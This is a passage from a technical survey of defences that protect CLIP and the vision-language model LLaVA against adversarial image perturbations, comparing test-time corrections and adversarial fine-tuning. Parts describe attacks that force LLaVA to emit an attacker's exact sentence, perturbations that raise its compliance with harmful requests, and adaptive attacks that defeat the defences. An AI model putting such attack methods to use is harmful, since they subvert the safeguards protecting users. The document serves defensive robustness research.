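A diffusion purifier needs an additional large network and often takes a second or more per image. Another group of defences needs less compute and uses only CLIP, without changing its weights. These defences add noise to the image or make altered copies of it, measure how the embedding changes, and use the result to correct the pixels or the embedding.

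### False stability

Xing and colleagues noticed an odd property of attacked images while developing TTC (test-time counterattack). They added random noise n to an image x and measured how far the embedding f(x) moved, relative to its length:

τ(x) = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Weak noise, up to about 4/255, moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". Only stronger noise moved the attacked embeddings further, which is the effect DiffCAP assumes.

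Their explanation treats the encoder as linear near the image, so the embedding moves by about ‖J n‖, where n is the noise and J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixel values. PGD moves the image in the directions that change the embedding fastest, and random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. This does not quite prove the point, because noise spreads evenly over all directions. For uniform noise of up to ε, the average squared movement is ε²/3 times the sum of the squared entries of J. False stability therefore requires this sum to be smaller at the attacked image, and the argument does not show why it should be. It is safer to treat the effect as an empirical finding.

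*Beyond False Stability* tested a wider range of noise and found that the embeddings of attacked images move less than those of clean images under weak noise, but more under strong noise. This reversal appeared with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes of colour and geometry, and for attack strengths from 1/255 to 8/255. The paper proposes that an attack pushes the embedding into a small, isolated region. Weak noise leaves it there, while strong noise moves it out and towards the embeddings of noisy clean images. Consistent with this explanation, the difference between clean and attacked images largely disappears in adversarially trained encoders.

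Strong noise alone restores many predictions, as expected if it frees the embedding. On images attacked at 4/255, adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 raised a large CLIP model's accuracy from 0.01% to 60.5%, averaged over eight datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to about 65.5%. Most of the methods below try to get the same benefit with less loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Test-time counterattack

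TTC uses PGD against the attacker. It processes each image as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still in place.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and run PGD to find the change δ that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with no pixel value changing by more than 4/255.
4. Take a weighted average of the changes after each step, add it to the image and classify the result. With two steps, the last one gets 87% of the weight.

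The operator does not know the correct class, so the counterattack can only push the embedding away from its current position. Leaving the attacker's region often restores the correct class because the picture still shows the original object, but *ATAC* argues that the objective does not favour the correct direction.

On 16 datasets attacked at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. Unoptimised random noise of the same maximum size reached only 3.9%. At 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five steps instead of two and reached 20.6%. With five steps, clean accuracy fell sharply on some datasets, including from 59.7% to 34.0% on ImageNet. An operator has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong an attack will be, and Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three.

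Raising the threshold also improves accuracy on attacked images at the expense of clean accuracy. At 1/255, moving it from 0.1 to 0.4 raised accuracy on attacked images from 18.1% to 44.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 47.8%. The threshold mattered even more for the larger CLIP model in *Beyond False Stability*. Counterattacking every image left clean accuracy at 21.3%, and TTC's weak-noise test raised this to 61.7%. A strong-noise test, which intervenes only if noise of 24/255 moves the embedding by more than 0.85, raised it to 73.2%. Accuracy on attacked images was about 70% in all three cases. The strong-noise test is therefore a clear improvement, at least against attackers who do not try to evade it.

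Several later methods refine the counterattack. DOC, by Jiang and colleagues, searches in more varied directions, and MAC, by Kim and Um, uses several altered views of the image to guide the search. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adjusts the strength of the added noise for each image, then combines predictions over altered copies. It reports 75.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, compared with 28.8% for TTC.

### Moving the embedding towards a noisy average

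The correction can also act on the embedding directly, without any optimisation. Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, propose AOM (anchor-guided one-step linear movement). AOM makes about ten copies of the image with different Gaussian noise, averages their embeddings to get an anchor, and moves the original embedding along the line towards it:

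f_corrected = f + α (f_anchor − f)

With α = 1, the result is the anchor itself. With α above 1, it lies beyond the anchor.

A simple model shows why going beyond the anchor can help. Suppose the attack has shifted the clean embedding c by a, so that f = c + a, and the noise removes a fraction ρ of that shift, so that f_anchor = c + (1 − ρ)a. The corrected embedding is then

f_corrected = c + (1 − αρ) a

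If ρ is 0.7, stopping at the anchor (α = 1) leaves 30% of the shift, while α = 1.2 leaves 16%. If a stronger attack reduces ρ to 0.3, α = 1.2 leaves 64%. A clean image has no shift to remove, but the noise still moves its embedding by b, so the correction introduces an error of αb.

In *Beyond False Stability*, raising α from 1.0 to 1.4 increased accuracy on attacked images from 58.9% to 73.7% but reduced clean accuracy from 62.3% to 53.9%. Applying the correction only to images that failed the strong-noise test kept clean accuracy at 72.9% and accuracy on attacked images at 72.4%. Uniform noise worked about as well as Gaussian noise, so the strength of the noise seems to matter more than its type.

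Defend-CLIP, a 2026 method by Brahma and Biswas, keeps AOM's correction but decides when to apply it by comparing the embedding's movement under two noise levels, d_low and d_high:

r(x) = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

False stability makes d_low small for an attacked image, so r is large. Defend-CLIP intervenes when r exceeds 0.35.

### Setting the strength for each image

AOM and Defend-CLIP use one noise level and one α for every image, so they suit only a narrow range of attacks. ReACT-CLIP, from August 2026, uses r to set the noise level as well. Its developers attacked images from Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. For each budget they found the noise level that restored the most predictions, and they fitted a straight line to the four results:

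σ(x) = 0.03 + 0.042 r(x)

ReACT-CLIP adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.072 (about 18 steps on the 255-step scale) to an image with r = 1, and 0.156 (about 40 steps) to an image with r = 3. It then builds the anchor from ten copies of the image, each with noise at that level, and applies the correction with α = 2.

ReACT-CLIP uses a second signal to help detect weak attacks, whose r values overlap with those of clean images. It slightly shifts, blurs and recolours the image and measures how much the class probabilities change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It corrects the image only if r plus this divergence reaches 0.7. Among the images that CLIP classified correctly, this rule left 95.4% of the clean ones unchanged and caught 93.2% of those attacked at 1/255. With r alone and a threshold of 0.35, the figures were 74.2% and 85.2%.

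At 16/255, ReACT-CLIP scored almost 50 points higher than Defend-CLIP, which scored 10.6%. *ReACT-CLIP* attributes this gain to the per-image noise level, but part of it comes from the larger α. With α at 1.2, the value Defend-CLIP uses, ReACT-CLIP scored 40.2%, and raising α to 2 added the other 20 points or so.

### Adapting the prompt and purifying the embedding

CLIP's answer also depends on the text prompts that describe the classes, and some defences change those. R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) makes 64 altered copies of each image and adjusts learned vectors in the text prompt with one optimisation step. It then averages the predictions, giving less weight to copies whose embeddings are far from those of the other copies. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns defensive prompts for each test image on both the visual and the text side. SS-TPT (Kim and Um, 2026) uses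 measures of stability and suitability to guide the tuning.

Prompt tuning may add little to R-TPT's protection beyond what averaging provides. On the eight datasets in *Beyond False Stability*, accuracy on attacked images was 55.1% with a plain average over altered copies, 61.6% with R-TPT's weighted average, and 61.9% with the complete method, which includes prompt tuning.

*CLIPure* (2025) applies the idea of diffusion purification to the embedding instead of the pixels. It moves the embedding towards positions more likely for a natural image. One version estimates this likelihood with a diffusion model over embeddings, and the other uses cosine similarity, so it needs no generative model.

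### Running time

*ATAC* timed TTC, R-TPT and its own method on 1,000 images, using one RTX A6000 GPU and averaging over six datasets.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 images | Relative to undefended CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.6 | 1× |
| ATAC | 18.4 | 5× |
| TTC | 20.7 | 6× |
| R-TPT | 916.3 | 252× |

TTC and ATAC take about 0.02 seconds per image, which is practical for most uses, while R-TPT takes almost a second. ReACT-CLIP computes no gradients, and most of its computation is 14 passes through the image encoder.

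Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification. AOM, ReACT-CLIP and ATAC correct the single vector that CLIP compares with sentences, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses a separate vector for each patch. A good classification score therefore does not show that the same correction would protect an LVLM. TTC alters the image itself, so an operator could pass the result to an LVLM without further changes.

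### Scores against an attacker who ignores the defence

*ReACT-CLIP* compares these methods on 12 datasets, using a mid-sized CLIP model and ten steps of PGD. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| DOC | 62.9 | 43.7 | 32.4 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
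| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

ReACT-CLIP has the highest accuracy on attacked images at every perturbation budget and lowers clean accuracy by only about one point. The ranking of the other methods depends partly on their settings. *ReACT-CLIP* reports that AOM reaches 72.7% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at 1/255 and 55.1% on clean ones, while *FPT-Noise* reports 47.5% and 81.4%.

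All the attacks in the table target plain CLIP. The attacker has CLIP's weights and the class names but does not know whether a defence will be applied, and the attack's gradient never passes through a defence. *ReACT-CLIP* states this assumption and notes that the papers on TTC, AOM, Defend-CLIP, DOC, MAC and R-TPT also make it.

The flat row for ReACT-CLIP is good evidence that it can usually undo the damage when someone perturbs an image to fool plain CLIP, without being given the size of the perturbation. It did so even at 24/255 and 32/255, which are outside the range it was calibrated on.

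The same row does not establish that ReACT-CLIP is robust at 16/255. An attacker with that budget could also submit the images made at 1/255, on which accuracy was 58.5%, so 59.8% overestimates worst-case accuracy. With 100 PGD steps on nine of the datasets, accuracy rises from 59.0% at 1/255 to 64.3% at 16/255, almost equal to the 64.6% on clean images. The larger budget makes the perturbation easier to detect and reverse, when it should help the attacker.

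Using more kinds of attack does not fill this gap if they all target plain CLIP. ReACT-CLIP kept 58% to 61% under AutoAttack on the same nine datasets, but AutoAttack also targeted the undefended model. The extended tests in *Beyond False Stability* include PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), but the attacks are computed on CLIP before any defence is applied, so EOT has no random step to average over.

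### How a perturbation reveals the correct answer

ATAC scored so well on attacked images that its developers looked for a flaw in the test. The method computes the embeddings of five altered copies of an image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and the shift from the original embedding to each:

dᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f(x)

If the shifts point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity to their mean d̄ above 0.85, ATAC treats the image as attacked and replaces its embedding with f(x) + 7d̄. (The formula printed in *ATAC* has the opposite sign, which would move the embedding away from the copies. This is presumably a slip, since the text describes a recovery direction.)

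ATAC scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 4/255, which is higher than either its own score on clean images (79.4%) or undefended CLIP's (85.1%). The gap was wider on Country211, where the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph comes from. CLIP classified 15.3% of the clean photographs correctly and ATAC 16.5%, but ATAC classified 65.6% of the attacked ones correctly. Since CLIP could not identify the country in most of the clean photographs, the extra information must have come from the attack.

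The gradient shows how. An untargeted attack maximises the loss on the correct class y. Leaving aside the normalisation of the vectors, the gradient of that loss with respect to the image embedding f is

∇L = (1/T) (Σₖ pₖ tₖ − t_y)

where tₖ is the embedding of the sentence for class k, pₖ is the probability CLIP gives that class, and T is a constant called the temperature. However the probabilities change during the attack, the term −t_y stays. The attacker looks up the correct answer and then pushes the embedding away from it, step after step. The resulting shift a contains a large component along −t_y.

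A defence that estimates a and reverses it adds a component along +t_y. In the model used above for AOM, the corrected embedding is c + (1 − αρ)a. If αρ is greater than 1, the corrected embedding overshoots the clean embedding c and is closer to the correct sentence than c was. ATAC multiplies the mean shift by 7, so the reversed perturbation can outweigh the image itself in the final embedding, and the method may largely be classifying the perturbation.

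*ATAC* tested this explanation by varying how much the attack depends on the correct class. The figures are average accuracy in percent over six datasets, and all attacks were computed on plain CLIP.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong answer | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| PGD away from the original embedding, without any label | 10.0 | 37.5 |
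| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

An attack that stops early leaves a smaller shift in the embedding for ATAC to measure. An attack towards a chosen wrong class pushes the embedding away from the class the model currently favours. Its gradient includes −t_y, the term that pushes away from the correct class, only while the model still gives that class some probability. Reversing such an attack moves the embedding away from the chosen class but doesn't clearly show which of the others is right. Under this kind of attack, ATAC's accuracy falls by more than half, while the attack is practically no less effective against undefended CLIP. An attacker could therefore remove most of ATAC's advantage by choosing a target class, without knowing that ATAC exists.

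ATAC scored 98.3% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 127.5/255, which shows how far these scores can be from worst-case accuracy. An attacker with that budget can turn every photograph into the same grey square, because no pixel value is more than half the range away from mid-grey. No classifier could then do better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

*ReACT-CLIP* found the same problem in AOM and Defend-CLIP and calls it label leakage. It tested the correction on the images that CLIP had already misclassified, about a third of more than 140,000. At some settings, CLIP classified about two-thirds of these images correctly after an attack followed by the correction, but almost none after the correction alone. With the strongest corrections, accuracy on attacked images reached 85.3%, although CLIP scores only 66.5% on clean ones. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, leakage inflated accuracy by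 only 0.5 to 4.5 points.

To prevent this, the comparison on 12 datasets attacks only images that CLIP classifies correctly. Accuracy can then no longer rise far above the clean figure, which was the most obvious sign of the problem, but the cause remains. The perturbation still points away from the correct class, so reversing it still brings the embedding back. All the attacks on ReACT-CLIP in the paper are untargeted, so its scores may benefit in the same way. An attack towards a chosen class would be an easy way to test this.

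### When the attacker includes the correction

A stronger test optimises the perturbation through the defence. *ATAC* did this for its own method and for TTC, using two strategies for each. One lets the correction happen and maximises the loss on the corrected result. The other aims to fool plain CLIP without triggering the correction. Both make the triggers differentiable by replacing the yes-or-no decision with a steep, smooth curve. For TTC, the attack approximates the counterattack with a single step, as Xing and colleagues suggested.

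The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255. The last column is for PMG-AFT, an encoder fine-tuned on attacked images, under an ordinary PGD attack with full access to its weights.

| Dataset | TTC, attacker ignores it | TTC, attacker knows it | ATAC, attacker ignores it | ATAC, attack avoids the trigger | ATAC, attack goes through the correction | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 86.3 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
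| Caltech256 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 90.9 | 47.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 |
| Pet breeds | 24.6 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 45.8 | 10.8 | 5.1 |
| Car models | 12.8 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 18.3 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Satellite images | 13.6 | 0.8 | 66.6 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| Textures | 11.4 | 0.4 | 76.1 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Average | 16.5 | 1.1 | 79.7 | 24.6 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

The averages come from the six rows and differ slightly from the published 76.7% and 7.2% quoted earlier for ATAC.

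Under the informed attack, ATAC loses nine-tenths of its accuracy and TTC loses almost all of it. Part of TTC's loss may be due to the weaker version used in that test, which had a counterattack limit of 2/255 instead of 4/255. The figures are all consistent with a sample of 240 images per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little.

Avoiding ATAC's correction worked less well than attacking through it. *ATAC* explains that fooling the classifier conflicts with avoiding the correction, because pushing hard against the correct class makes the shifts consistent, which triggers the correction. An attacker can choose the better strategy for each image, which would lower accuracy further. These attacks also used only ten steps, so the 7.7% accuracy is an upper bound, and a longer search might bring it close to zero.

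The paper describes the remaining accuracy as nontrivial and counts the time the attack takes as an advantage, since attacking ATAC took four to six times as long as attacking TTC. But the attack took only 0.65 seconds per image, which is too little to deter an attacker.

The ReACT-CLIP paper does not test the method against an attack of this kind. ReACT-CLIP should be easier to attack than TTC, because it has no inner optimisation to approximate. Every step apart from the decision to intervene is a smooth function of the image and some random noise. An attacker could replace the decision with a smooth curve, as in the tests on ATAC, and average gradients over the noise. How much of the 60% would remain is unknown, but the fall of the closely related ATAC suggests that ReACT-CLIP may also do badly.

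### Comparison with adversarial fine-tuning

Fu and Zhang divide defences for CLIP into training-time methods, test-time adaptation and training-free methods. They note that adversarial fine-tuning, the main training-time method, takes a lot of computation and may not generalise to all attacks. Most training-free methods seem to score far higher than it in published results, and *ATAC* concludes from its own results that test-time defences are superior. In the comparison on 12 datasets at 4/255, three fine-tuned encoders (TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE) scored between 0.9% and 5.6%. Seven of the eight test-time defences scored between 23% and 61%, and the eighth, Anti-adversary, scored 0.7%.

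However, the ranking compares a worst-case test of fine-tuned encoders with a best-case test of inference-time defences such as TTC, because the attacker had the model's weights but not the operations at inference. The weights are a fine-tuned encoder's whole defence, so the attacker knew everything about it, whereas with TTC the attacker knew only the model being protected.

ATAC's lead over PMG-AFT disappears once the attacker knows both defences. On the six datasets in the table above, ATAC then averages 7.7%, PMG-AFT 7.6% and TTC 1.1%. ATAC still does better on clean images, averaging 57% on these datasets against 34% for PMG-AFT, and it needs no training. An operator who mainly expects ordinary images and attackers who don't account for the defence may therefore prefer ATAC.

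The fine-tuned encoders in these comparisons are also weak examples of their kind. Xing and colleagues trained theirs on Tiny ImageNet, a set of low-resolution images. *Beyond False Stability* reports that a larger FARE encoder, fine-tuned on full ImageNet, kept 25.9% accuracy at 4/255 on eight datasets. DeltaCLIP, trained on attacked images at a much larger scale, kept 49.9%. These models and datasets differ from those used to test ATAC, but no training-free correction has shown comparable accuracy against an attacker who knows about the correction.

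An operator can also add TTC to a fine-tuned encoder. When Xing and colleagues did this, accuracy at 1/255 rose from 26.5% to 29.1% for TeCoA and from 20.0% to 33.9% for FARE. The attacker in that test knew the fine-tuned weights but not TTC. Against an attacker who knew both, adding TTC might not help and could even reduce robustness, as adding an inference-time defence did for four of the robust image classifiers that Croce and colleagues re-tested.

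## Training the vision encoder on attacked images

TTC, ATAC and the other corrections add a step at inference and leave CLIP's weights unchanged, so an attacker can optimise through that step. Adversarial training instead changes the weights. The developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it to give the right output anyway. The model then needs no extra step at inference, so it runs at its usual speed.

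### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst loss an attacker can cause small:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it with PGD. With the settings that Schlarmann and colleagues used, one training step goes as follows:

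1. Take a batch of 128 photographs from ImageNet.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each photograph, with a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 2/255 or 4/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed photographs.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step against it.
5. Discard the perturbations, which fitted the old weights, and take the next batch.

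Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. This is justified if PGD found the true maximum. Otherwise, the model learns to resist a weaker attack than the budget allows.

Training on attacked images takes about eleven forward and backward passes per batch instead of one. Fine-tuning a trained model still takes relatively little computation, because two epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images are enough. Schlarmann and colleagues put the total at about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

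### TeCoA and its dependence on class names

Mao and colleagues introduced the first such method for CLIP, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2022. It treats CLIP as a classifier. Let φ be the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and t_k the sentence for class k. The score of class k is the cosine similarity f_k = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

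L_TeCoA = −log( exp(f_y) / Σₖ exp(f_k) ) = −f_y + log Σₖ exp(f_k)

Implementations usually divide the scores by a temperature first. PGD changes the image to raise this loss, while training updates φ to lower it and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that TeCoA's loss sums over only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so it does not stop the encoder from distorting an image's relation to any other sentence. After TeCoA training at 4/255, a large CLIP model scored 75.2% on clean ImageNet photographs, about the same as before. But its average on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 54.2%, and its accuracy at identifying car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%.

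The other weakness is that cosine similarity ignores length, so cos(aφ(x), ψ(t)) equals cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) for any positive number a. Training can therefore change the length of each image's vector by any amount without affecting the loss. This does not harm a CLIP classifier, but an LVLM passes the vectors, without normalizing them, to a projection layer that was trained on vectors of the original lengths. Retraining the projection layer would fix this but would require extra compute.

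### FARE and the original embedding

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, drops the class names. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and trains the new encoder so that its output for an attacked image z stays close to the original output for the clean image x:

L_FARE(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖² over z, subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

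The original encoder computes the target vector, so training needs no labels or captions and could use any collection of images. The loss also penalises changes in the vector's length.

A theorem in the paper connects this distance to classification. For any sentence t,

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_org(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min(2/‖φ_org(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖) · ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖

If the original vector has length 20 and the new one lies within a distance of 2, no sentence's similarity to the image can change by more than 0.2. The same proof works with φ(z) for an attacked image in place of φ(x). The theorem explains why the training objective makes sense, but it guarantees very little, because the limit can be loose and the theorem does not bound the distance itself, which training only makes small on average. On ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255, the mean squared distance for FARE was 81.9, so a typical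 distance is about 9. At that distance, the theorem limits the change in similarity to 0.1 only for vectors longer than 180.

When the training loss is small, the embeddings of clean images also stay close to their old positions, so an operator can put the new encoder into an existing LVLM. The projection layer and the language model then receive roughly the input they learned to process. The mean squared distance between the new and old embeddings of clean images was 292.7 with TeCoA trained at 4/255 and 47.6 with FARE. It is a little surprising that the swap works, because Schlarmann and colleagues computed the loss only on CLIP's summary vector for the whole image, while LLaVA uses the individual patch vectors from one layer earlier. Training on all the vectors took more memory and brought no improvement.

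### Other objectives, and tuning the prompt

PMG-AFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keeps the TeCoA loss and adds two terms:

L = L_TeCoA + KL(P_adv ‖ P_org) + KL(P_adv ‖ P_clean)

P_adv and P_org are the class probabilities that the new and original models, respectively, assign to the attacked image, and P_clean is the new model's class probabilities for the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The first added term raised average accuracy on clean images from 47.0% to 58.3% and hardly changed robustness. Adding the second raised accuracy on images attacked at 1/255 from 28.4% to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. A round of training took 849 seconds, compared with 551 for TeCoA.

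The robust accuracy figures are probably too high. The same PGD attack left undefended CLIP with 17.4% accuracy, while ten steps at that budget left it with 2.7% in tests by Xing and colleagues. PMG-AFT still beat TeCoA under AutoAttack, but both scored lower, at 17.9% and 10.3%.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replace FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. The encoder being trained processes both the clean image and the attacked one, giving R_c and R_p, and the loss is

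L = −½ [cos(R_p, stop(R_c)) + cos(R_c, stop(R_p))]

"Stop" means that training treats that vector as a constant. Without it, the encoder could learn to give every image the same vector, which would minimise the loss but make the encoder useless. Hossain and Imteaj argue that squared distances separate similar from dissimilar images poorly in high-dimensional spaces. For vectors of length 1, though, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so the two measures differ only in how they treat length. Cosine similarity ignores length, so Sim-CLIP brings back TeCoA's second weakness. The loss also doesn't compare the new embeddings with the original encoder's, so only the short training and small step size keep them close to those the LVLM was trained on.

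Adversarial prompt tuning leaves the image encoder frozen and changes the text prompt. According to Fu and Zhang, APT was motivated by the observation that robustness depends strongly on the prompt's wording, and it learns a more robust prompt. AdvPT learns prompt vectors that match the embeddings of attacked images. Both train far fewer parameters than encoder fine-tuning. But the frozen encoder still gives an attacked image a badly displaced embedding, and better class prompts cannot help an LVLM that receives the embedding directly. Wang and colleagues also tried learned prompts on the image side. With the PMG-AFT loss, these reached 22.7% robust and 36.0% clean accuracy, compared with 32.0% and 55.7% for training the whole encoder.

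### What a robust encoder does for LLaVA

Later work still uses the 2024 experiments with FARE as its reference point. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The number after each method's name in the table is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255. The task score averages CIDEr on two captioning sets and accuracy on two question-answering sets, so it is useful only for comparing encoders. "Exact output" is the share of attacks at 4/255 that made LLaVA produce the attacker's string.

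| Encoder | Task score, clean | Task score, 2/255 | Task score, 4/255 | Exact output (%) | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 100 | 84.5 |
| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 3.3 | 75.9 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 2.0 | 80.8 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 0 | 72.2 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 0 | 76.3 |

With the FARE-4 encoder, an attack at 4/255 still lowers LLaVA's task score from 65.0 to 26.3. However, none of 150 attempts to force an exact output succeeded, with 10,000 steps per attempt.

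These results are compatible because the two attacks require very different changes to the model's output. To lower a score on VQAv2, the attacker needs one wrong word, and many wrong answers are close to the right one. To force "Sell your stocks", the attacker must make each token in an unrelated sentence the most likely next token. On the original encoder, an attack at 4/255 moved the embedding by a mean squared distance of 903.8, compared with 81.9 for FARE-4. The embeddings an attacker can reach with FARE-4 evidently include those of similar scenes, but apparently none that leads to the attacker's sentence. In one example, LLaVA with FARE-4 described a train at a platform as a yellow train on the tracks both before and after the attack.

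Zero successes in 150 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The test also predates the smoother optimiser that was later used to force models to output exact text where plain PGD had failed. The change is still large, because the same search succeeded every time on the original encoder.

On harmful requests, the baseline without an attack matters. The table gives the number of requests, out of 40, that LLaVA complied with.

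| Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

A robust encoder prevents most of the additional compliance that the perturbation causes, even when the perturbation is four or eight times as large as those used in training. It does not reduce LLaVA's compliance with requests that the model grants without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because attacks of this kind were still improving.

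### The cost on clean images

Every encoder in the table is worse than the original on clean images, and the loss varies by task. FARE-4 lowers LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy from 74.5% to 68.3%, a loss of about a twelfth. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, accuracy falls from 37.1% to 27.6%, about a quarter. In zero-shot classification, FARE-4 loses 3 points on everyday objects (STL10), 21 on flower species and 44 on satellite images, where it scores 18.3% with ten classes. A plausible reason is that training against small pixel changes teaches the encoder to ignore faint detail, which makes up most of small print and satellite textures.

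LLaVA also makes more mistakes about which objects are present. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds. FARE-4 lowers this score from 84.5 to 76.3. Schlarmann and colleagues describe this as hallucination, but F1 also falls when the model misses an object. In one of their examples, LLaVA with TeCoA-4 answered that there was no person in a picture full of people. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell less, from 64.5% to 62.3%.

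A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing the perturbation budget used in training. FARE-2 scores 71.1 on clean tasks, only 5 points below the original, but scores 6 points lower than FARE-4 under attacks at 4/255. The learning rate has a similar effect. On a smaller encoder, a tenfold increase raised zero-shot accuracy at 4/255 from 21.9% to 23.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 48.6% to 44.4%.

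### Why later papers report FARE near 1%

Schlarmann and colleagues report that FARE-4 keeps 32.4% zero-shot classification accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, averaged over 13 datasets. *ReACT-CLIP* reports 0.9% for FARE at the same budget, and Xing and colleagues report 1.5%. A reader who sees only the later figures might conclude that FARE does not work.

The papers tested different encoders. The 32.4% is for ViT-L/14, the large CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses, which has about 300 million parameters and cuts the image into 256 patches. The later papers used ViT-B/32, which has about 90 million parameters and cuts the image into 49 patches. Xing and colleagues also trained their version at 1/255 on the 64-by-64-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet, with two PGD steps instead of ten. *ReACT-CLIP* reports nearly the same scores for FARE on individual datasets, such as 19.6% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255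 in both papers, so it probably used the same weights.

Schlarmann and colleagues separate these factors in an appendix. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) provide a further check with their own training run in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*.

| Encoder | Training images | Training budget | Accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
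| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 32.4 | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 21.9 | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 17.9 | Cui and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 2.9 | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | Tiny ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.7 | Xing and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 1.5 | Xing and colleagues |

The smaller encoder accounts for about 10 of the 31 points between the highest and lowest figures, and the smaller training budget accounts for another 19. The difference in test attacks cannot explain the gap, because the higher figures come from the stronger attack. That attack used two Auto-PGD runs of 100 steps each, while Xing and colleagues used ten steps of plain PGD.

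The 3.7% for training at 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet is harder to explain. Xing and colleagues describe a training attack that takes two steps of 1/255 each. If they kept those steps when they raised the budget to 4/255, an attack starting from the clean image could change a pixel value by at most 2/255, and the encoder would have seen few images near the 4/255 limit.

FARE loses more robustness than TeCoA when the attacker exceeds the training budget. With ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 1/255, FARE fell from 38.0% at that budget to 2.9% at 4/255, while TeCoA fell from 38.2% to 9.6%. Testing encoders trained at 1/255 against 4/255 attacks therefore puts FARE at a particular disadvantage.

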